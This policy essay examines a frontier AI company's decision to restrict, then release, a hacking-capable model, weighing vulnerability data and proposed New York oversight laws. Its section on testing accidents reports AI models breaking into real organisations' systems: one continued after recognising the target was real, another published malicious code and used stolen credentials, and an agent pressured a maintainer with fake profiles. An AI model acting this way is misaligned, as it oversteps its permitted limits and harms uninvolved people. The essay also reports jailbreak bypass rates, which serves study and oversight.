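Anthropic sold Fable 5, which passes hacking requests to a model that succeeded in 9% of attempts on the Firefox test. The charge would be fair if Anthropic had instead sold Mythos 5 to everyone with its cyber safeguards lifted. Axios reports that when the company first previewed its Mythos-class models, it said wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards, so it did not invent this condition in June to justify the sale.

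Two months is a short time to build safeguards, though, and Marcus's suspicion is more plausible here. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch, which fits its claim that safeguards were the main obstacle. But computing power was also short. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its standard subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity. This gives some support to the view that a chip shortage contributed to the April restriction.

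The general release also made safety depend on the classifiers, which the April decision had not. Anyone who got past them completely would have a model at least as good at building exploits as the one Anthropic had withheld. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. The release was consistent with the April warning, but it was riskier than continuing to withhold the model.

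In September, Anthropic let every Fable 5.1 user search source code for flaws, which is harder to reconcile with what it wrote in April. It had restricted Mythos Preview partly to keep attackers from finding the unpatched flaws the model had found, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in November. Anthropic could reply that other models could find many of those flaws by then, and that its own Opus 5 already allowed such searches. The safeguards still block exploit-building, the ability Graham named at the Council, so Anthropic's current practice fits the testimony better than it fits the April case for restriction.

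## Does restricting a model reduce the danger?

Restricting Claude Mythos Preview probably made attacks on software somewhat less likely for a few weeks or months in the spring and summer of 2026. The benefit then faded because OpenAI had a model of similar ability on general sale by the end of April and maintainers fixed flaws far more slowly than Anthropic reported them. The restriction also did not prevent accidents during testing, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

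### The head-start argument

Anthropic never claimed that it could keep this ability from attackers for good. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they wanted defenders to begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. The argument has four steps:

1. Attackers can't use the model, because Anthropic decides who gets it.
2. Defenders use it in the meantime to search their own software for flaws.
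3. They fix what they find, and users install the fixes.
4. Comparable models reach attackers later, when there is less left to exploit.

If defenders find flaws but don't fix them, attackers will come across the same faulty software a few months later, with better tools. Defenders will also have no time to fix anything if comparable models arrive almost immediately.

Carlini and colleagues based their optimism on the history of fuzzers, automated tools that look for crashes. When fuzzers came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders too, "eventually". They accept that attackers could gain more in the short term, the period the restriction was meant to cover, if the leading laboratories are careless about releases.

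A weakness of the comparison is that a fuzzer finds a crash, but a skilled person still has to turn it into a break-in. Mythos Preview can do both, so the harm while defenders catch up could be much worse than it was with fuzzers.

### Keeping the model from attackers

Anthropic may have lost full control over access almost immediately. On 23 April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group of people, including an Anthropic contractor, had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release. The group had guessed where to find the model, partly from information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI. According to the report, the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

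Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, but it does not appear to have confirmed the access. If the report is right, the group did little harm, but it needed only a contractor and a good guess to get in. People with worse intentions could have done the same and kept quiet about it.

Anthropic has confirmed a different intrusion, into its business systems. In October, eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* that researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, had used AI agents to get in through another company's software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic said the intrusion was limited and had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations, source code or model weights. It accused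 Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, matter most for the head-start argument because a thief who copied them could run the model without terms of use or monitoring. Anthropic says this did not happen. But the weak point in both cases was an outside supplier, and every organisation that joins Project Glasswing has its own suppliers and contractors.

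### Turning a head start into fixes

Defenders got to use the model first but were slow to benefit from it. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported. Actual protection was lower, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, whether or not users have installed it. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so users who delay the update may be in more danger than before.

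In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports why Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks defenders can't simply use AI to work faster. Chismon argues that attackers get a clear signal when something works, so they can leave an automated system to keep trying, while defenders often get no such signal. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access or stop part of the business, so a person has to weigh each change and answer for it. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched fix that took down the same systems.

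If Chismon is right, Mythos Preview sped up a part of the work that was already fairly quick. The head start was still of some use to companies that own their code, such as Microsoft and Mozilla, but much less for software that a few volunteers maintain.

### A timing example

Suppose Anthropic reported a serious flaw to a project's maintainers on 7 April, the day it announced the model. If the maintainers released a patch on the last day of the 90-day window, Anthropic could keep the details private for another 45 days.

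| Date in 2026 | Days after the report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic reports the flaw |
| 30 April | 23 | The AI Security Institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5 is public |
| 6 July | 90 | The maintainers' deadline passes |
| 20 August | 135 | The last day on which the details could stay private |

The date in the second row comes from Willison (2026), who on 30 April linked to the British AI Security Institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and described the model as comparable to Mythos. The institute confirmed the comparison in May, reporting that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April result on the simulated company network.

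So a comparable model was available after 23 days, and the flaw could have stayed private for another 112 days. The launch partners had received Mythos Preview several weeks before the announcement, which gave them a head start of perhaps one to two months. That is enough time for a full-time security team to fix the worst flaws in a product, but not to work through thousands of reports.

Anthropic's 30-day limit for serious flaws, which takes effect in January 2027, would not have closed the gap either, because the company will usually wait another 30 days after a patch to publish the full technical details. For the flaw in the example, that wait would have ended on 6 June, more than five weeks after the GPT-5.5 evaluation.

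However, 23 days probably understates the head start, because the partners had a stronger version of Mythos Preview than the one GPT-5.5 had matched. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was three or four months of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5.5. At that pace, a rival would have caught up with the partners' version in about August, close to the end of the 135 days. The estimate is rough, because Epoch's ranges for the two models overlap.

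A rival model may also be able to do more than the public can get it to do. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, made the true and important point that anyone could use GPT-5.5. But the institute tested what the model can do, and OpenAI tries to stop customers from using its models for attacks. Those protections were fairly weak. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 59% of requests when the company tested attempts to get around its cyber rules. Other safeguards, such as monitoring, may catch some of the rest. A criminal with a GPT-5.5 account probably got some, but not all, of the model's hacking ability.

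The general pace of progress limits this kind of head start. In February, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. At the faster rate, that length nearly doubles during the 135 days that a flaw may stay private. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend, although the institute had only six long tasks to judge them by.

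### OpenAI's results in December

By December, OpenAI's models had the strongest published hacking results. On December 1, the institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with much stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had beaten in April. The institute had planted weak points in its earlier simulations for models to find, but it planted none in this one.

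Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the test range took five months to design, build and secure, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the price would hardly deter a criminal. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that they had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

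The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect how the models behave with safeguards on, as they are for the public.

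The missing security team may matter most. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, or avoiding detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The institute used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, which may explain the apparent conflict with its result. A company that watches its network closely may still be able to stop a model like this, though neither result proves it.

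The institute has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so nobody can say how Anthropic's would do. Still, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale in November, about seven months after Anthropic judged a less proven model too dangerous to sell. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its cyber rules, which is much better than 59%, but about one in 12 still got past the model. Anthropic can't protect anyone from those requests by restricting its own model, and OpenAI's safeguards can't make up for a gap in the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable models.

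### Open-weight models

A developer cannot restrict an open-weight model after releasing it, because anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the falling cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to commercial models without the developer's permission.

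The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The automated attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. This suggests that most of the AI-assisted attacks in late 2026 relied on software that constantly searched for organisations with an unprotected password or old server, and didn't depend on a model like Mythos Preview.

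The same evidence partly supports the restriction. Attackers clearly use whatever models they can get, and they would probably have used Mythos Preview if Anthropic had sold it to them in April. They might have used it to find new flaws as well as the old, neglected ones. But the restriction helps only until open-weight models are as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits.

### Accidents during testing

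The Hugging Face break-in that Kokotajlo described to the Council happened during an OpenAI test, and Anthropic has had accidents of the same kind. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment.

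In the case with the worst impact, Opus 4.7 got into a company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It kept going after it recognised that the company was real. In another case, Mythos 5 published a harmful program in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company. In its written reasoning, it had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. In the last case, an unreleased research model broke into a company and stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

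The models broke in using basic methods, such as trying weak passwords, so none of the break-ins required the exploit-building skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. A developer has to test a model's hacking ability before deciding whether to restrict it. These break-ins happened during that kind of testing, so a more cautious developer that tests more could cause more accidents unless it also seals off its test environments properly.

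Anthropic found the cases, the earliest of which dated from April, only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. It then reviewed 141,006 test runs, stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review and notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 21 colleagues wrote to Dario Amodei on 10 August, asking Anthropic to release the logs and answer 17 questions (Casar 2026). One of the best questions concerned Anthropic's view that these were mostly operational failures and that the models had sincerely believed they were in a simulation. The published evidence for this was the models' own written reasoning, and Casar and his colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's research had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour.

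Anthropic replied on 24 August, and on 2 September Casar called the reply "insufficient". He wrote that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. For instance, it had not said how often in the past year its models had acted outside their limits during internal use. Anthropic had told him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented all three incidents, but he objected that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. He demanded full answers by 15 September.

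Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold some of the logs, since they could expose the organisations its models broke into. It had promised to publish one transcript with light redactions. But the risk of exposing those organisations doesn't explain why it wouldn't tell Congress how many times its models had overstepped their limits, which is the strongest part of Casar's complaint.

Anthropic later tested two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of the Mythos 5 case. The newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still "at concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

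Outside testers have had accidents too. Casar's first letter cites a 4 August report by the AI Security Institute that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person in charge. The institute is about as responsible a user as Anthropic could choose, so choosing users carefully doesn't remove this risk. Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, according to Martin's September article.

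### Vulnerabilities and attacks in 2026

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new vulnerabilities for the year by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers says AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase. Only about 0.5% of the year's flaws are credited to Anthropic, though this excludes many that Glasswing partners found in their own products.

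Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that VulnCheck describes as stable. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, a stable share means that twice as many have been exploited. If the share was also 1.4% in 2025, the number of exploited flaws rose from just under 700 to about 1,400. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports a similar increase. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives the group's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%.

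Cisco's security researchers found a smaller increase in exploited flaws. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already exploited. The sources use different lists and periods, so the gap between 37% and almost 100% may not mean much. They show that exploitation rose, but no faster than the number of published flaws.

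The 1.4% figure is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard for these statistics, has a policy of not dividing exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations can now register vulnerabilities, which raises the published total, so the share can fall even if the number of exploited flaws stays the same.

British officials saw the danger as still to come. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both can be true, because attackers may be using AI for break-ins they would previously have done by hand.

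Nobody can tell from these figures what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The modest rise in exploitation could mean that the restriction worked. It could equally mean that attackers were slow to change their habits, or that they had no need for new flaws while so many old ones were open. The public also had access to a comparable model, GPT-5.5, for most of the period. And some attacks from 2026 will come to light only later, since a flaw is listed as exploited only after somebody notices an attack.

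A better test would count how often someone else found a flaw after Anthropic had reported it but before the maintainers fixed it. Anthropic's ledger records only duplicates among its own findings, but maintainers would often know when someone else reported the same flaw. If this was rare, the months of secrecy probably protected users, and a general release would have put many more people in a position to find those flaws. If it was common, attackers were probably finding the flaws too, and defenders had already lost their head start on them.

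## Can anyone outside Anthropic check such a decision?

Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check such a decision. In December 2026, the outsiders who could see the most of the company's work were evaluators it had invited, and they could not stop a release. The federal government took a model off the market in June but did not explain the danger. The New York City Council has proposed making independent validation a condition of sale, but its bill is poorly suited to a model like Claude Mythos Preview.

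### What an outsider would need

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, judged the risk and chose who got access. An outsider would have to run the model with its safeguards off and see every result, including the failures, to confirm that judgement. The outsider would also need the version customers receive, which Britain's AI Security Institute did not have in April. Results for rival models matter too, because withholding a model achieves little once people can buy a similar one elsewhere.

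Test results can't show whether Anthropic chose the right customers. To check that choice, someone who thought a rural hospital should have had the model would need the full list of partners and Anthropic's reasons for leaving others out, but the company has published neither.

The effect of an outsider's objection to a release depends mostly on its timing. The British institute was still testing the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic put the model on sale in June. An evaluator who finishes a week after the release can warn people, but customers already have the model. So an outsider needs advance notice, the right to publish without the company's permission, and somebody with the authority to act on the warning.

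A mistaken decision to withhold a model is harder to spot than a mistaken decision to release one. Once a model is on sale, thousands of people can test it and complain. If the company withholds it, only people who have accepted the company's terms can test it.

### The ten bills

Council Speaker Julie Menin unveiled her package of ten bills on 25 September, ten days before the hearing. The Council numbers its bills as "Intros", and these are Intros 2599 to 2606, 161 and 504. All ten were still proposals on 26 October, when the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published its written testimony. It is unconfirmed whether the Council has voted on any since.

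The bills that matter most for a release decision are Intro 2602 on validation, Intro 2605 on whistleblowers and Intro 2600 on lawsuits. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, gives the Chamber's view of the package and some information about the other bills. Intro 2599 sets rules for chatbots, Intro 2601 deals with reports of AI incidents, and Intro 504 deals with deceptive deepfakes. Tomkowitz does not discuss Intros 2604, 2606 and 161 individually, but he supports the package's emergency planning and its protection for workers who report dangers in good faith, which are probably in two of those three bills.

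Intro 2603 would require companies to disclose certain information about their AI tools and would ban false or misleading safety claims. It might have applied to Anthropic's June announcement about Fable 5, which did not mention that the 1,000 hours of jailbreak testing were done on a different model. A city lawyer could at least have asked whether the omission was misleading.

### Independent validation

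Intro 2602 comes closest to an outside check on releases. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the package, explains that an outside validator would have to approve an AI model before anyone could advertise, sell or deploy it in the city. The validator would check the model's security and privacy protections, data quality, outputs and bias, plus anything the city's Cyber Command added. The bill would also require a "kill switch" in each system. The business and the validator could each face a $25,000 penalty per violation.

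The bill would probably have covered Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic never put it on general sale. JPMorgan Chase, one of the launch partners, is based in Manhattan, and AlleyWatch mentions no exception for models available only to a few chosen customers. If so, Anthropic would have needed a validator's approval before the bank could use the model in New York.

It is less clear that a validator would have tested the model's ability to hack. A model can have good data, little bias and strong privacy protection and still write exploits for other people's software. "Security" may mean only that the model itself is hard to attack. Cyber Command could add a test of hacking ability, but it would struggle to find someone to run it. The British institute needed five months to prepare its hardest simulated network, and few private firms could do the same.

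The validator also has to be independent. AlleyWatch points out that the bill does not say who may act as a validator or who certifies them. If developers choose and pay their own validators, a strict validator may lose customers to a lenient one. Fining validators as well as developers is a sensible answer, although $25,000 may be too little to change anyone's behaviour.

A single $25,000 fine would be trivial for Anthropic, but Menin has said that the penalty would apply to each agent in a swarm. A business that ran 1,000 unvalidated agents would then face $25 million in fines, which would matter to a large company and ruin a small one.

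Anthropic could easily have provided a kill switch, since it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June. The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded. Read strictly, the rule would therefore bar such models from the city, and it is up to the Council to say whether it intends that.

A New York bank waiting for a validator would also have lost part of its short head start over attackers. The bill doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company, so it apparently wouldn't apply to the break-ins during Anthropic's own hacking tests unless the city counted testing as deployment.

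The word "deploy" is also a problem for ordinary businesses. AlleyWatch asks whether a Brooklyn accounting firm with an AI assistant, or a clinic that uses AI to transcribe notes, would be "deploying" the underlying model. Neither could inspect or certify that model. The Council could fix this by adding a sentence that limits the duty to developers. A threshold for the most capable models would address much of the Chamber's complaint that the bill treats low-risk tools like dangerous ones.

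### Rewards for whistleblowers

Intro 2605 would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines the city recovers. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes it as a pilot for the first programme of its kind in the nation. The bill would not require developers to do anything new, but it might bring out facts that no test can reveal. For example, an employee might know whether security was Anthropic's real motive for withholding Mythos Preview.

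That employee would probably have earned nothing for saying so. The reward is a share of a fine for breaking the law, and no known law stopped Anthropic from limiting which customers could use the model. The bill would have been more useful if Anthropic had released the model widely without the validation that Intro 2602 requires. Even then, a share of one $25,000 fine is small next to an AI researcher's salary, so the reward would matter only if the city collected many fines at once.

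Chen quotes Menin as saying that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard". Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward, publicly or in confidence. For someone who fears losing a job, protection probably matters more than a reward. Jacob Coxon went public in September with no bounty on offer. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had opened a whistleblower portal for AI workers eight days before Menin announced her package, so employees already had a place to report concerns, and the bill would add a financial reward.

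### A right to sue

Intro 2600 would let individuals sue an AI company when someone exploits its failure to maintain reasonable safeguards and causes foreseeable harm. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) gives the example of a jailbroken tool that harms New Yorkers. A lawsuit comes too late to stop a release, but a court can order a company to hand over its emails and test results, which outsiders otherwise see only if the company agrees.

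The bill could have applied to Mythos Preview from its first day. If the people who reportedly accessed the model without permission had used it to shut down a New York hospital, injured patients would have had a fair argument that Anthropic's safeguards were not reasonable. According to the same report, the group attacked nobody, so there was no harm to sue over.

The bill as AlleyWatch describes it would not seem to cover Claude's break-ins at three organisations during testing, because the models caused that harm themselves, without an outsider exploiting a safeguard. That is a strange gap, since a developer has more control over its own tests than over a stranger's attack.

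The requirement that the harm be foreseeable could discourage openness. Anthropic published a long account of what Mythos Preview could do, which a plaintiff could use to prove that the company foresaw the harm, while a developer that tested less would leave less evidence. A court can reduce this problem by asking what a careful developer would have found, but a legal duty to test would reduce it more.

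Suing also works only if the company can pay. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) reports that Menin asked the company witnesses whether they had liability insurance for catastrophic risk, and none could confirm it. An insurer would be a useful outside check because it would have its own money at stake and could demand test results before setting a price. The Chamber opposes both the right to sue and the whistleblower reward, arguing that they may encourage speculative lawsuits and raise costs without making anyone safer.

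### The companies' answers

ABC News reports that the company witnesses said they were open to some of the Council's suggestions, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said their advanced products need regulation. These statements commit the companies to very little, because a company can support incident reporting and still oppose validation.

Jumaane Williams, the NYC Public Advocate, asked which guardrail they would fight hardest. Those responses would be more useful, but he published the question without the answers. He called much of the legislation "common-sense measures".

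Gioino recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval to release AI would be a disaster. Anthropic, by contrast, accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent procedure. At the hearing, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer called for an extremely strong safety case, but the developer would apparently judge that case itself. Intro 2602 would give part of that job to someone else.

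### New York State's rules

New York State already has a law for large AI developers, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She signed an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The amendment sets up an office to oversee developers' transparency and reporting, which AlleyWatch says is within the Department of Financial Services.

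The main duty, to write, publish and follow a safety framework, does not apply to large developers until 1 January 2027, according to PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. The framework must cover catastrophic-risk thresholds, third-party checks and the protection of unreleased model weights, among other things. A developer that has to describe its outside checks may still choose weak ones.

The amendment is clearer than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy about what counts as a release. The New York State Senate text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, copying, modification or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's launch partners used Mythos Preview to secure their own software, so under this definition Anthropic deployed the model when the first partner got it, weeks before the public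 announcement.

The law would still not have specified whether Anthropic should withhold the model. It mostly requires a developer to publish and follow its own framework, so the quality of the check depends on what the developer wrote. An earlier New York State Senate text of the Act called for requirements specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them.

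State Senator Andrew Gounardes wants to require outside checks. His bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), dates from 15 May, and a matching New York State Assembly bill followed on 29 July. Large developers would have to hire independent experts every year to verify that they comply with the state's safety and transparency rules, and the public would get summaries, according to SmithMoses' *Require Outside AI Audits*. The bill was in a Senate committee in July, and SmithMoses put its chance of passing at 31%.

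This is a better design than Intro 2602 for checking on a company like Anthropic in one respect, because it applies only to large developers and not to the accounting firm. But Anthropic went from internal use to its first outside partners in about a month, so a yearly review could easily miss the whole decision. The review would also check whether Anthropic had kept its promises, so a developer that released a dangerous model without breaking any promises would pass.

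### Federal power and government testing

The federal agreement of late September is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face bad publicity, and perhaps pressure from officials, but no penalty a court could enforce.

The federal government has a much stronger tool in export controls. Its June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the most powerful outside intervention in any of Anthropic's releases, but it was also one of the hardest to examine because it lacked detail. Such an order can stop a safe release as well as a reckless one, and nobody outside the government could easily tell which had happened.

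The British government's AI Security Institute produced the best independent evidence about Mythos Preview, but it cannot order an American company to hold a model back. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised early access to American government testers. That access could give officials technical grounds for their next order, if the company provides it and they use it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

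On 15 October, ten days after the hearing, Anthropic said in "An update on independent evaluators" that it had given access much like an employee's to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

This is the most promising of the existing checks. Someone with an employee's access could see the failed tests, the version that customers will get and perhaps the discussions about whom to give it to. The arrangement came six months too late for the decision on Mythos Preview, but METR's staff could in principle still review that decision. The right to publish without a veto matters a great deal, because evaluators who need permission to criticise tend to criticise less.

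Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but the comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them or ignore their orders. METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them, and they can report a bad decision but can't reverse it.

OpenAI made a similar move in November, when it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay could matter if an assessor objects just before a launch.

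One compromise is to let an industry body employ the examiners. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded oversight body, a plan that Stan reports Alex Turner criticised before the Council. Industry money would not necessarily undermine such a body, since many regulators are funded by fees from the companies they supervise. But those regulators have legal powers, and the companies can't stop paying when they dislike a finding.

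### City, state or Washington

Menin argues that the city should act because nobody else has. She told Gioino that the city regulates everything from barber shops to nail salons, while AI has very little regulation. She used to run the city's consumer protection department and taught a course at Columbia University called "When Cities Take the Lead", about what cities should do when the federal government deregulates or fails to act. In her view, rules help the industry because people need "to have faith in the product itself".

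The record in Washington supports her. By Gioino's account, the first federal AI bill dates from 2017 and did not pass, and nine closed-door Senate forums in 2023 produced a roadmap but no bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but President Trump then set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over such laws. It sued Colorado first, and five weeks later the state removed most of its own law. A city that passed Menin's package might well be sued too.

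The city has regulated AI before. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) cites Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers automated hiring tools and was the first of its kind in the country. In November 2025 the New York City Council (2025) announced a package of measures on city agencies' use of AI, with "enforceable standards" and a new oversight office. A separate bill, in committee as of June, would create an office to handle complaints about AI that breaks consumer protection law, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). These measures cover hiring, city agencies and consumers in New York, where the city has clear authority and can see the results.

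AlleyWatch replies to Menin that a barber shop has an address, whereas a developer can build a model in California, train it in another state and serve it from a third, so it is hard to say where the regulated activity takes place. If Chicago, Boston and Austin each answered that question differently, companies would face a patchwork of rules. AlleyWatch expects some companies to block New York customers or delay launches there. A startup of 14 people can't hire more compliance staff the way Google can, with its roughly 14,000 employees in the city.

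The Chamber makes much the same argument for businesses that use AI, and says most of the state's small firms worry about a patchwork of state laws. It wants the Council to ask whether the bills are still needed now that the state has the RAISE Act. It also wants standards in place before any penalties, which is fair for Intro 2602 because that bill would fine people under rules that nobody has written yet.

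The threat that AlleyWatch describes is more credible for startups than for Anthropic. A company that sells to banks is unlikely to give up New York. If it has to validate a model for JPMorgan Chase, it can use the same results everywhere, so a city rule could improve releases across the country, as Menin hopes.

But a city cannot protect itself from hacking by controlling what people buy there. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone except New Yorkers, a criminal in another state could still have used it against a New York hospital. State law has the same weakness, and federal law has it to a lesser degree because some attackers work from abroad. This is a strong argument for national rules on models that can break into computers, but anyone who makes it still has to say what should protect the hospital until Congress acts.
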